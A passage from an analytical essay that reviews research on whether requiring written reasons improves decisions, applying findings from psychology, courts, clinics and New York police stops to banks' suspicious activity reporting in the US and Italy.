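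The café's analyst reaches her conclusion on 22 April and then writes the narrative, which she knew all along a report would need. Her situation is much like that of the participants who took a position before writing. She probably also has some idea of what her readers want, since Fox had heard of examiners who judged banks by how many reports they filed. The notes she makes while undecided are closer to the condition that produced more complex thinking. If the result carries over to banks, an auditor who wants to know what counted against filing will learn more from those notes than from the narrative.

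Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion and do not know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy, cares more about how people decide than about which answer they choose, is reasonably well informed, and has a legitimate reason to ask. Even then, harder thinking can make judgements worse. In another 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Boettger found that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details about the person whose behaviour they were predicting. An analyst who wants to show that she considered everything could similarly let harmless facts about the café's owner weaken a strong signal.

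People at work often answer to several audiences. *Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever the colleagues they felt answerable to would accept, rather than the most accurate information. A compliance officer may face similar pressure from the bank's lawyers, its examiners and the managers who want to keep a profitable customer.

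### Answering for the process or the outcome

Researchers distinguish between process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability, in which they answer for its results. Anti-money-laundering supervision relies mostly on process accountability. Examiners check whether the bank followed its procedures, and the bank may never learn whether a customer it reported was a criminal.

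Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported in 1992 that people who expected to justify their decision strategy put less extra money into a failing project than people who expected to answer for the results. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this finding, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could and found no effect, either then or with a stronger accountability instruction.

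In his better-known 1976 study, Staw found that people who had made a decision themselves invested more in it after it went badly than people who had inherited it. An analyst who cleared the café in February might be reluctant to report it in April for the same reason. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists one mixed and one failed replication of this study, and the preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for it.

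The kind of task may matter more than the kind of accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people learned to predict a score from several cues. Process accountability improved their judgement when each cue added its own fixed amount to the score, but gave no such advantage when the meaning of one cue depended on another. Deciding whether to suspect money laundering is often a task of the second kind. A wire transfer to a foreign furniture wholesaler is normal for a furniture shop but odd for a café, and a rise in cash matters more if card sales are flat.

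*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments, found almost no overall difference, 0.09 of a standard deviation in favour of outcome accountability. People performed better under outcome accountability on complex tasks, by 0.48 of a standard deviation, and better under process accountability on simple tasks, by 0.96. This split is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding. Results still varied enormously among the complex tasks and among the simple ones. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated the tasks' complexity, and they gave the lowest possible score to inventing ideas for a new product. The list of experiments also gives identical group sizes, 207 and 215, for a forecasting tournament and an unrelated computer simulation, which looks like a copying error.

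The forecasting tournament is more informative than the pooled figure. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their methods, both or neither over ten months. Forecasters who answered for accuracy made better predictions than those who answered for methods, and the gap grew with time. But those who answered for methods shared their knowledge more effectively, which improved the accuracy of people who read their explanations. This is good evidence that a duty to give reasons can produce understanding in the sense used here, because the readers became better at predicting events. However, everyone eventually learned the outcomes of those events, an advantage that readers of SARs mostly lack.

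In *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Sluga repeated one of the tasks de Langhe and colleagues had used. Process accountability again led to better performance than outcome accountability, but by a much smaller margin. In another experiment, where people had to combine past data with feedback, outcome accountability had a small advantage. Sluga concluded that the differences were small, variable and as likely to favour one kind of accountability as the other, and suspected that journals had published too few null results.

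*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) gives a reason to doubt that even the favourable results apply to organisations. Experimenters usually tell participants that they will have to explain their process, but not what a good process would be, so participants have to think rather than simply do what the evaluator approves of. Organisations have manuals, training and approved methods, and their staff can satisfy a reviewer by following them even when the methods are poor. In a later experiment that Sluga describes, Patil and colleagues supplied an explicit standard. When the standard did not suit the task, people held accountable for following it did worse than those held accountable for results. A bank that checks its analysts against a written procedure also benefits only if the procedure is good.

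### Explaining a mechanism and explaining a choice

People who have to explain how something works can find that they understand it less well than they thought. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants, starting with 16 Yale graduate students, to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The participants then wrote step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell less for knowledge of countries' capitals, and did not fall for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking biscuits.

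The narrative in most suspicious activity reports (SARs) is closer to a film plot, because it tells who moved money, when and to whom. An analyst can probably judge how well she knows that story before she writes it. Explaining how the monitoring software turns a year of transactions into a score of 0.91 is more like explaining how a helicopter works. If an examiner asked a manager to write out each step, the manager might discover gaps in the bank's understanding that nobody there had noticed.

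Asking people to explain how something works also differs from asking them to justify it. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that Americans who tried to explain how a policy would work, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, lowered their ratings of their own understanding and took less extreme positions. People who only listed reasons for their positions did not become more moderate. In three preregistered replications that Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published in 2021, explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of their understanding but did not moderate their positions. An examiner who asks a manager why 0.80 is a suitable threshold invites a list of reasons. Asking how last month's alerts would have changed at 0.75 would better test the manager's knowledge.

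Looking for reasons can also make a choice worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of expert tasters. The average correlation with the experts was 0.55 for students who simply rated the jams, but 0.11 for those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. In a second study, 243 students considered which university courses to take, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people concentrate on whatever is easy to put into words, whether or not it had affected their preference, and then adjust the preference to match.

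An experienced analyst may sense that an account is wrong before she can say why. If she has to name a reason first, she may give too much weight to the size of the deposits because it is easy to state. The parallel with the students is loose because they were judging taste and did not have to defend their ratings to anyone. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn found in 1989 that analysing reasons disrupted people's attitudes more when they knew little about the subject, which suggests the danger is greater for new analysts.

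People can also give fluent reasons for choices they never made. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then taste or smell their choice again and explain it. The researchers had secretly swapped the contents of the containers. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, so in most cases they explained why they preferred the product they had just rejected.

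People are sometimes more aware than this of how they decide. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* notes that people are often more confident in a choice when it is a better one. Still, an investigator can check a narrative's dates and amounts against bank records but could not tell from the file that an analyst had misreported her motive for filing.

### Judges and doctors who had to write reasons

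The experiments closest to a duty to give reasons tested professionals on the kind of decision they make at work. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave serving Chinese judges a case to decide. Some judges received a version that included material meant to make them dislike the defendant. This material affected judges significantly less when they had to write down their reasons before deciding than when they went straight to a decision.

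A year later, *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) again found that legally irrelevant facts could sway Chinese judges, who used a range of legal techniques to justify the biased result. The paper also observed that judges rarely reveal such influences in their opinions. Together, the two papers fit what Tetlock and colleagues found about timing. Writing out reasons can restrain a judge who has not yet decided, but it can also help a judge justify a biased decision already made. To get the restraining effect, a bank would have its analyst write out the case for and against filing before she chose an outcome in the case-management system.

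Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, studied 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Sweden. They asked some of them to give reasons on both sides before judging how far a witness's criminal record affected his credibility. Exposure to the record produced little bias in either group. Giving reasons reduced it slightly among the professionals and made no detectable difference among the lay judges. Training may therefore be necessary for the technique to work, but the experiment could not have shown a large benefit because there was so little bias to remove.

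The strongest evidence outside the laboratory comes from American clinics, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that the drugs cannot treat. A trial protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describes a computer prompt that appeared when a doctor ordered an antibiotic for such an infection. The doctor had to type a justification, which other clinicians could see in the patient's record. If the doctor typed nothing, the software entered "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A doctor who cancelled the order did not have to write a justification.

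A small pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect. In the main trial, which covered 47 practices, inappropriate prescribing fell from about 23% to 5% among doctors who saw the prompt and from 24% to 13% in the control group. The prompt therefore accounted for a fall of 7 percentage points, the figure given in the systematic review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. A year after the researchers removed the prompt, inappropriate prescribing had risen from 6% to 10% among the doctors who had seen it, while it was still falling in the control group. Doctors who had instead received emails comparing them with their best-performing colleagues kept more of their improvement.

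The trial shows that having to write a reason can change decisions, but perhaps not because anybody learned from it. Doctors had to write only if they chose the option the researchers wanted to discourage, so the prompt worked partly like Takáts's fee on reports. In banking, analysts write mainly when they decide to report. If the extra work influences them as it influenced doctors, it should push them towards closing alerts, against the pressure for defensive filing. Supervisors who wanted more careful closures would need to require written reasons for closing alerts instead.

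Such a rule could easily seem to improve decisions when it has improved only their documentation. *Clinicians’ Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing* argues that failing to document an appropriate reason is functionally the same as prescribing inappropriately. By that measure, a clinic could improve its record by documenting appropriate reasons while prescribing exactly as before.

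### When an empty reason is enough

In a study published in 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz looked at the people who receive reasons. Experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. They gave either no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), or an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

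| Reason given | Agreed when the request was for 5 pages | Agreed when the request was for 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving none when the favour was large. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people respond to the familiar form of a request when little is at stake, and consider its content when agreeing would be a greater burden. Each group asked about five pages had only 15 or 16 people, so the gap between no reason and an empty one was five people. Valerie Folkes partly replicated the study in 1985 and found that people did distinguish between reasons, agreeing more readily when the cause was outside the asker's control.

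An examiner working through fifty routine files has little at stake in any one of them. She may accept a sentence such as "activity consistent with customer profile" because it appears where a reason should be. She is more likely to read a file closely if prosecutors have just charged the customer. Supervisors could raise the stakes for routine files by having a second examiner re-check some of them and compare the results.

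### From the laboratory to a compliance department

Most of these experiments lasted one session, and many of the participants were students. A bank analyst may write hundreds of narratives a year. Even if the first few make her think, she can later reuse phrases that reviewers have accepted, and a single-session experiment cannot detect this. She also rarely decides alone, so the person who writes the reasons may not be the one who made the decision.

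The tone of the demand may also matter. Patil and colleagues suggest that asking people to help the evaluator understand a decision treats them as competent, while ordering them to defend it can make them feel distrusted. They think experimenters have tended to be friendlier when asking about process, which could explain part of that approach's apparent advantage. Bank staff, by contrast, answer to an agency that can fine their employer.

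In the laboratory, the person who judges the reasons usually has all the relevant information. Sluga points out that at work the person giving reasons often knows more than the person hearing them, and that nobody seems to have tested how much this weakens accountability. This is a serious gap for banking, because neither FinCEN nor an examiner has spoken to the café's owner. Intelligence analysts also know more than their overseers. A chapter in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warned that accountability was "no panacea" for them and called for controlled field trials before agencies changed their rules.

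Sluga ran one experiment with bank staff, although they were loan officers, not compliance analysts. They chose between pairs of hypothetical loan applications under high or low accountability while a device tracked their eye movements. Those under high accountability seemed to look at more of the information, but the sample was too small to support a conclusion, and most of the officers looked at nearly everything on the screen anyway. Loan officers also eventually find out which borrowers defaulted, whereas the analyst who reports the café may never learn whether she was right.

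## What reporting data show about supervision, quality and use

Italian banks give each suspicious transaction report a risk score from 1 to 5 when they file it. The UIF, Italy's FIU, then gives the report its own score, using an algorithm and its analysts' judgement. Researchers can use the two scores to study whether pressure from supervisors makes banks file better reports or just more of them.

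### Italian banks before and after an inspection

In their 2019 working paper, Gara and colleagues compared Italian banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspectors from the Bank of Italy or the UIF visited 325 of the 736 banks in the study. Only 25 of these inspections were mainly about suspicious transaction reporting. But 192 led to action against the bank, such as a letter of reprimand or a proposed fine, in 77 cases because of a problem with its reporting.

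When inspectors found a suspicious transaction that an Italian bank had not reported, they also required the bank to explain why, and they could propose a penalty if they thought the explanation inadequate. American supervisors, by contrast, do not expect a bank to record why it decided not to file a report.

The inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports a quarter before their inspections and 40 afterwards. That comparison exaggerates the effect of inspection, partly because the second average gives more weight to large banks. Gara and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among uninspected banks from the change among inspected ones. If inspected banks went from 20 reports to 26 while similar uninspected banks went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect would be six minus two, or four reports.

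The method assumes that reporting in both groups would have changed in the same way without inspections. Gara and colleagues checked that it had moved together in the quarters before the inspections. The results below come from their preferred version, in which they also weighted the uninspected banks to resemble the inspected ones in type, size, region, past reporting and an earlier UIF measure of compliance.

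| Reports per bank per quarter | Average in the sample | Estimated effect of an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 20.0 | +3.6 |
| Low risk, by the UIF's score | 10.0 | +1.6 |
| High risk, by the UIF's score | 10.0 | +1.7 |
| Low risk, by the bank's own score | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| High risk, by the bank's own score | 12.9 | +2.2 |

An inspection increased reporting by about 18%. Slightly more than half of the extra reports were high-risk by the UIF's score, compared with half of all reports. The extra reports should have been worse than the usual ones if banks had started reporting customers they previously thought too innocent to mention. This is good evidence against the crying-wolf model as a description of these inspections, although the average report did not clearly get better either.

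Inspections that ended without action had little detectable effect. Gara and colleagues think this makes sense, because a bank that passes an inspection has learned that its reporting is good enough. When supervisors did take action, they led a bank to file about four more reports a quarter, of which 2.5 were high-risk by the UIF's score, and made it 20 percentage points more likely to file at all.

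After an inspection, the share of reports that banks rated high-risk rose by about 7 percentage points, while the share that the UIF rated high-risk did not change significantly. Gara and colleagues suggest that banks may have improved their checks and sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to look more diligent. If the second explanation is right, part of the banks' response to inspection was to give the same kind of report a higher risk rating.

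A high score from the UIF is only an official's opinion of a report. *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, added data on what investigators did with the reports. The increase again included reports that proved relevant to investigators. The paper also found suggestive evidence that, after an inspection, banks made more effort and became better at screening transactions.

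This is the strongest evidence from bank reporting that supervisors can get more information from banks without lowering its quality. But inspectors did not choose banks at random, and the weighting can only correct for measured differences. The preferred comparison looks at the quarter just after the inspection, so it can't show whether the effect lasted. The averages also obscure large differences between banks. In half of the quarterly observations, a bank filed two reports or fewer, while Italy's major banks averaged 345. The effect was much larger at big banks. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy, which gave them data unavailable to outsiders but also meant they were judging their employer's inspections.

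The study also cannot separate the effect of demanding an explanation from the effect of threatening a penalty. A bank that had to explain why it missed a transaction might have improved its reporting because it found a fault in its monitoring, or because it feared a fine. Supervisors could test this by requiring explanations from some banks without threatening a penalty and checking whether their reporting improved as much as that of banks facing one.

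### Evidence that Italian banks cry wolf

Evidence from a few years earlier is less favourable. In 2009, Italy introduced the risk-based system of the 2005 European directive, which was meant to produce fewer useless reports. According to *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), the UIF dismissed 7.5% of the money laundering reports it analysed in 2008, 20.7% in 2009 and 13.1% in 2010. The rate fell to 4.0% in 2011 and was 5.4% in 2012.

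They attribute the initial jump to banks requiring less evidence before filing, and the later fall to a new computer system at the UIF. Both explanations are plausible, but dismissals depend on how the UIF assesses reports as well as on the reports themselves. The UIF could have dismissed fewer reports in 2011 even if banks' reporting had not improved, and more in 2009 because banks were still learning a new procedure.

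Their statistical analysis of Italian provinces adds less than it seems to. They can't observe how much evidence banks require, so they infer it from the ratio of reports to crimes such as fraud and drug trafficking, taking a higher ratio to mean that banks require less evidence. They then find that banks file more reports for each euro of business where they require less evidence, but this result is nearly built into the measure. The text also describes a negative correlation between the evidence banks require and the local rate of money laundering, whereas the results table gives a positive one. By the paper's own reasoning, a positive correlation would suggest that banks required too much evidence, not too little.

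The two Italian studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The surge in dismissals came in 2009 and 2010, but Gara and colleagues' data begin in 2012, when the dismissal rate was already lower than before the reform. A reform that changes every bank's instructions at once may well flood the UIF with reports for a year or two, but an inspection that catches one careless bank would not necessarily do so.

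Gara and Pauselli (2020), in *Looking at 'Crying Wolf' from a Different Perspective*, tried to estimate how many reports each bank should file. Their model predicts the number from each province using the bank's business there, the local risk of money laundering and the state of the local economy. Supervisors can look more closely at banks that file far fewer reports than predicted. This is a more careful version of the comparisons between similar-sized banks that Fox complained about in the United States. Gara and Pauselli conclude that Italian banks' reporting does not necessarily amount to crying wolf, even though Italy punishes only missing reports. However, the predictions of such a model are based on the banks' own reporting, so they would be too high if all the banks filed too many reports.

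### What the Italian police did with the reports

The UIF passes its reports to the Guardia di Finanza, the economic crime police, who decide whether to investigate. In *What Do Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture?*, Aziani and Nazzari (2023) used official statistics to track what happened to the reports from 2009 to 2020. The police analysed 882,185 reports and set aside 47.6% as irrelevant before any investigation. About one report in 19 gave them something useful for an investigation already under way, and about one in 100 led to new criminal proceedings.

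Aziani and Nazzari give the number of new proceedings as 7,712 in one place and 8,979 in another, which makes little difference to the ratio. More importantly, nearly nine in ten of the new proceedings for which they had details concerned something other than money laundering, such as fraud, tax crime or loansharking. In these cases, the bank may have correctly suspected wrongdoing but misidentified it. That might not matter to an investigator who only wants a lead, but it matters to anyone trying to learn from the bank's reasoning.

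The reports also seem to have become less useful as their number grew. Between 2009 and 2020, the number of reports the police analysed rose by 633%, while the number of people reported to prosecutors for money laundering rose by 98%. In 2010, the Guardia di Finanza opened 143 money laundering investigations in response to reports, about 30% of its total. In 2014 it opened 66 this way, or about 9%, even though it was opening many more investigations overall.

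Aziani and Nazzari see tentative support here for the crying-wolf theory, but they also suggest that the police may not have had enough staff to keep up. The two explanations are hard to separate in their yearly figures. The police analysed 17,245 reports in 2012 and found 71% relevant, compared with 19% of the 147,436 they analysed in 2017. But in 2012 they got through little more than a quarter of the reports they received, and in 2017 they were clearing a backlog. If the police had started with the most promising reports, the share found relevant would have fallen even if banks had not changed what they sent.

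In 2020 the UIF analysed about 775 reports for each full-time member of staff, or three to four per working day. At that rate, an analyst has roughly two hours to check whether the bank's account makes sense, and will rarely have time to reconstruct how the bank reached its decision.

Reports may be useful even when no case follows, if they discourage criminals. Aziani and Nazzari describe an earlier study of Italian provinces by dalla Pellegrina and others, which found that a 1% increase in reports relative to the size of the economy was associated with a 0.31% fall in the money laundering cases police recorded. The researchers interpreted this as deterrence. Because undetected laundering can't be counted, it could also mean that police were recording a smaller share of the cases that existed.

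### Reports and convictions in different countries

Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden compared the United States and the Netherlands in a 2009 article, *How to Dodge Drowning in Data?* After both countries moved to a risk-based system, reports increased and money laundering convictions fell in the United States, while reports fell and convictions rose in the Netherlands. Unger and van Waarden linked the difference to legal tradition. American supervisors relied on harsh penalties, while Dutch supervisors relied on cooperation and taught banks how to comply.

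This supports Takáts's view that heavy fines produce useless reports, but a comparison of two countries can't rule out other causes. The Dutch system also differs from the American one in collecting reports of "unusual" transactions. In Italy, Gara and colleagues found that action against a bank improved reporting, but a friendly visit did not. The studies may be compatible if moderate penalties after an inspection work better than the threat of a very large fine, as Takáts's model implies.

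*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) covers 28 countries instead of two, so the researchers could control for more of the differences between countries. They combined reports filed in the European Union from 2006 to 2014 with conviction figures up to 2016. The results look encouraging at first, since countries with twice as many reports per person had about 40% more convictions, and a country that increased its reports tended to have more convictions over the following three years.

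But both reports and convictions were rising across Europe in those years. When Jensen and colleagues controlled for this common trend and for fixed differences between countries, the relationship disappeared. They think political pressure may have raised both numbers by frightening banks into reporting more and prompting prosecutors to give money laundering a higher priority.

In the study's simplest model with both controls, a doubling of reports is associated with about 12% more convictions the following year. The margin of error runs from about 10% fewer to almost 40% more, so the result doesn't show that reports have no effect. The study also counts convictions in large and small cases equally, and omits convictions for other crimes. That omission is serious if the Italian pattern holds elsewhere, because most of the cases that reports started in Italy were for other crimes.

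American evidence makes a large number of reports harder to interpret. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) argues that banks under pressure to make profits adopt lax reporting policies, which attract criminals and so increase suspicious activity. American counties have more SARs where banks face more competition, earn less and have too little capital. In Takáts's model, by contrast, banks file a large number of reports because they are too afraid of fines.

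A lax bank may file fewer reports or more. It reports a smaller share of its suspicious customers, but it may have so many more of them that its total still rises. A supervisor who sees only that reports from a county have increased therefore can't tell whether the banks there have become more careful or more nervous, or have attracted more criminals.

### Who uses American reports

American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. That is about 13,000 a day, and up from 4.3 million in 2022. Published totals differ partly because some cover the calendar year and others the federal fiscal year, which runs from October to September. Some also count only banks, while others include casinos, money transmitters and securities firms. One SAR can report several types of suspicious activity,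 so adding up the figures for each type gives a total above 4.8 million.

Banks have long complained that these reports rarely get a response. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a survey of 19 of its members. These banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs in 2017. Among the banks that recorded follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of SARs led to one.

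The institute campaigns for lighter reporting rules, and its figure probably understates how much investigators use SARs. An agent can read a SAR in FinCEN's database and needs to contact the bank only for something more, such as the supporting documents. A well-written narrative might make a follow-up less likely.

IRS criminal investigators report far more use. In fiscal 2025, nearly 80% of their investigations had a main subject connected to a SAR, and 11.7% began with some kind of Bank Secrecy Act report (IRS, 2026). FinCEN describes the first figure as a share of only the cases that had any such report, which would lower it to about 71% of all investigations.

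The banks' 4% is the share of their reports that led to an inquiry, while the IRS's 80% is the share of its investigations that involved somebody a bank had reported. Even if nearly all of a few thousand investigations involved several SARs each, most of the 4.8 million could remain unread. A connection to a SAR also does not mean that the SAR helped. The IRS searched the database in 94% of its cases, so it would have found many reports on people it already suspected. SARs started about 10% of its investigations.

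The IRS also reports a 98% conviction rate for cases that used these records, but it gives no rate for cases that did not. Without that comparison, the figure may only show that prosecutors choose strong cases.

Unlike suspicious activity reports (SARs), the currency transaction reports that banks file automatically for large cash transactions contain no reasons. Institutions filed 21.5 million of these cash reports in fiscal 2025, more than four times the number of SARs. In two-thirds of new IRS investigations, the main subject had at least one cash report, but cash reports started only about 1% of investigations. A SAR was more than 40 times as likely as a cash report to start an investigation.

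The written reasons may not explain this difference, because SARs also differ from cash reports in covering only customers a bank already finds suspicious. An investigator might learn almost as much from a list of those customers' names. Researchers could test whether the reasons help by giving some investigators complete SARs and others the same reports without the paragraphs explaining the suspicion, then comparing the leads each group finds. The IRS values cash reports because their standard format gives it exact transactions to use as evidence. Nearly half of the investigations it opened had a main subject with a cash report for less than $20,000.

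At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to either kind of report ranged from 15.1% in international terrorism to 47.6% in organised drug crime. Government users searched FinCEN's data nearly 64 million times in the year. More than 61 million of those searches went through agencies' own systems, which can presumably run them without anyone reading a narrative. In a satisfaction survey of about 1,400 users, 86% said the data had been used to open an investigation or examination, although FinCEN warns that response rates were too low for the results to be reliable.

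Some officials read the reports. In all 94 federal court districts, the IRS leads or takes part in teams that meet regularly to review SARs and pass on leads. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated in 2020 that more than 70% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in their work between 2015 and 2018.

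### Why use is not understanding

An agent can use the café report by copying the furniture wholesaler's account number from it, without reading the bank's reasons or learning anything about how the bank decides. No agency publishes figures on how often a narrative helped somebody predict, test or correct a bank's decisions.

Banks could learn from investigators who told them what they found, but GAO reported in 2019 that this rarely happened. Some agencies gave banks general feedback or presented awards for helpful reports, but they did not regularly tell individual institutions how useful their own reports had been. Officials cited the confidentiality of investigations and the large number of institutions. GAO recommended that FinCEN find ways to give institutions more feedback on their individual reports.

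Congress then required the Justice Department to publish annual statistics on how its agencies used the reports. GAO found in 2022 that the department's first report left out the new statistics because its agencies did not collect the necessary data. The government was therefore not recording which of the written reasons it required from banks had proved right.

The US and Italy have both tried to improve this. In March 2025, the IRS's criminal investigators started a programme called CI-FIRST to give banks feedback they can act on. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, new Italian instructions that took effect on 1 July 2026 set out how the UIF tells institutions what became of their reports. Neither measure has yet produced evidence that banks report better as a result.

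Feedback matters more if reports take a lot of staff time, and estimates of that time vary widely. FinCEN has estimated that a SAR takes an average of 1.98 hours, while the Bank Policy Institute's estimate is 21.41 hours. At 4.8 million reports a year, those estimates equal about 5,000 and about 57,000 full-time jobs.

The two estimates probably count different work. FinCEN's mainly covers reviewing a case, deciding whether to file, and writing the report. A bank also has to run monitoring software and sort through many alerts that lead nowhere. If the analyst spends two hours on the café, her colleagues may have spent another ten closing false alarms to find it. The higher figure comes from large banks and would be too high for many smaller filers, such as money transmitters that file large batches of simple reports.

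GAO examined the cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at 11 banks in 2018. It ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million, or between 0.4% and 2.4% of operating expenses, and tended to burden smaller banks more. These figures cover much more than suspicious activity reports. They also can't show whether the reasons banks give in those reports are worth the money, because nobody has measured the benefit.

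### Police stops with a recorded outcome

New York's police collected the information that is missing from bank reporting. An officer who stopped someone in the street had to tick boxes on a form, the UF-250, giving reasons for the stop, such as "furtive movements" or "suspicious bulge". The officer also recorded on the form whether the stop led to an arrest or turned up a weapon, so researchers could compare the stated reasons with the results.

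Many of the reasons were a formality. Jeffrey Fagan and Amanda Geller argued in *Following the Script* (2015) that officers had learned stock combinations of reasons and used them instead of describing what they had seen in each stop. Fagan had also given expert evidence for the plaintiffs in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a lawsuit over the stops. The judge in that case noted in 2013 that officers ticked the box for a high-crime area in about 55% of stops, regardless of how much crime the area had. The share of forms that named no specific suspected crime rose from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009. About 12% of the 4.4 million stops in the case ended in an arrest or a summons.

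Other boxes were informative. In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff studied about 760,000 stops of people suspected of carrying an illegal weapon. They used earlier stops to build a statistical model of the chance of finding a weapon, given the reasons, the place and other circumstances, and then applied it to later stops. In more than 40% of those stops, the estimated chance was below 1%. The police could have found most of the weapons they found by making only the 6% of stops with the highest estimated chances.

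Goel and colleagues reduced the model to a points system that officers could use in the street. It gave three points if the officer had seen a suspicious object, and one point each for a suspicious bulge and for sights or sounds of criminal activity. It gave no points for "furtive movements", one of the reasons officers ticked most often. The system worked about as well as the full model.

This is understanding in the sense used here, since outsiders learned to predict which stops would succeed and could show the police how to make better ones. They needed a fixed set of reasons, a great many stops, and a record of each outcome, but they did not need officers to write especially thoughtful reasons.

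The evidence has its own weaknesses. Officers filled in the form after the stop, so those who had found a gun might have been more willing to say they had noticed a bulge. Nobody knows what officers would have found on the people they didn't stop, just as nobody knows what banks would have found by pursuing the alerts they closed. The result of a stop is also known within minutes, while a money laundering case can take years and may end in a conviction for something else.

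Even so, FinCEN could collect data more like New York's. It already asks banks to tick the types of activity they suspect, and agencies could record whether each SAR they opened had given them a useful lead. Analysts could then find out which grounds for suspicion tend to be right. In *Floyd*, the judge thought boxes alone were not enough and ordered the police to add a space for officers to explain each stop in their own words. A supervisor can learn more about a single stop from such an account, but written accounts are much harder to compare across a million stops than ticked boxes are.

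## Fieldwork in banks and the record of enforcement cases

Few outsiders watch bank staff write their reasons, because the reports are confidential and banks fear publicity. Researchers who have gained access to banks, or have interviewed people who work there, studied a handful of institutions, usually on condition that they keep the names secret.

For *Banks as security actors* (2022), Bosma had unusually good access, spending three months in a major Dutch bank reading internal guidance, joining meetings and watching an analyst work through alerts. Bosma also held 28 recorded and 15 exploratory interviews. The research covered Britain and the Netherlands and concentrated on terrorist financing, which is harder to spot than money laundering because the sums are small and often come from wages or benefits. Bosma sent draft chapters to the bank so it could check that they protected its anonymity.

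### From a hunch or a score to a reason

The analyst whom Bosma watched asked herself whether she would have moved the money the same way if she were the customer. Other staff described this kind of judgement as a "sixth sense", "an internal antenna" or a search for "a logical story". The analyst then studied the size and order of the payments, looked up company addresses on Google Street View and compared the bank's list of directors with the public register. On one account she noticed that the customer had no fixed expenses, which she recognised as a sign of a particular laundering method. In this case, a hunch led to a reason that another person could test by checking the account for rent or wages.

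Other grounds for suspicion may never reach the file. A data analyst told Bosma that a bank is not allowed to record a customer's faith but can guess it from donations to a mosque or a church. The analyst thought using such information in an internal investigation was different from putting it in a report. Some colleagues were more cautious. An analyst who opened a file because of a customer's religion might then write only about the cash she found in it, much as the café's narrative leaves out the new phone.

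For *Policing Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* (2012), Iafolla interviewed 40 tellers and managers at randomly chosen Toronto branches of one large bank. These employees fill in an internal form, and a central unit decides whether to send a report to Canada's financial intelligence unit. The bank did not allow Iafolla to watch them serve customers, so she described invented transactions and asked what they would do. Twenty-seven of the 40 said they would report a customer for behaving oddly, such as by wearing sunglasses indoors on a dull day, hurrying the teller or being too friendly.

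The tellers sensibly argued for recording impressions such as a customer's friendliness because the central unit cannot see the customer. But the unit has to trust those impressions, since nobody can re-examine friendliness later as they could a deposit.

*Suspicion-in-the-making* (Amicelle and Iafolla, 2018) extended this work with 30 interviews with officials at Canada's financial intelligence unit, banks' chief anti-money-laundering officers and related staff. According to the University of Waterloo's *Bank customers’ financial activities being heavily policed* (2018), banks gave their employees poorly specified indicators, and employees filled the gaps with their own ideas, including ideas about gender, race and age. Under official guidance, employees should treat behaviour, not people, as suspicious. An employee could follow that guidance by rewording a report and still report the same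 person.

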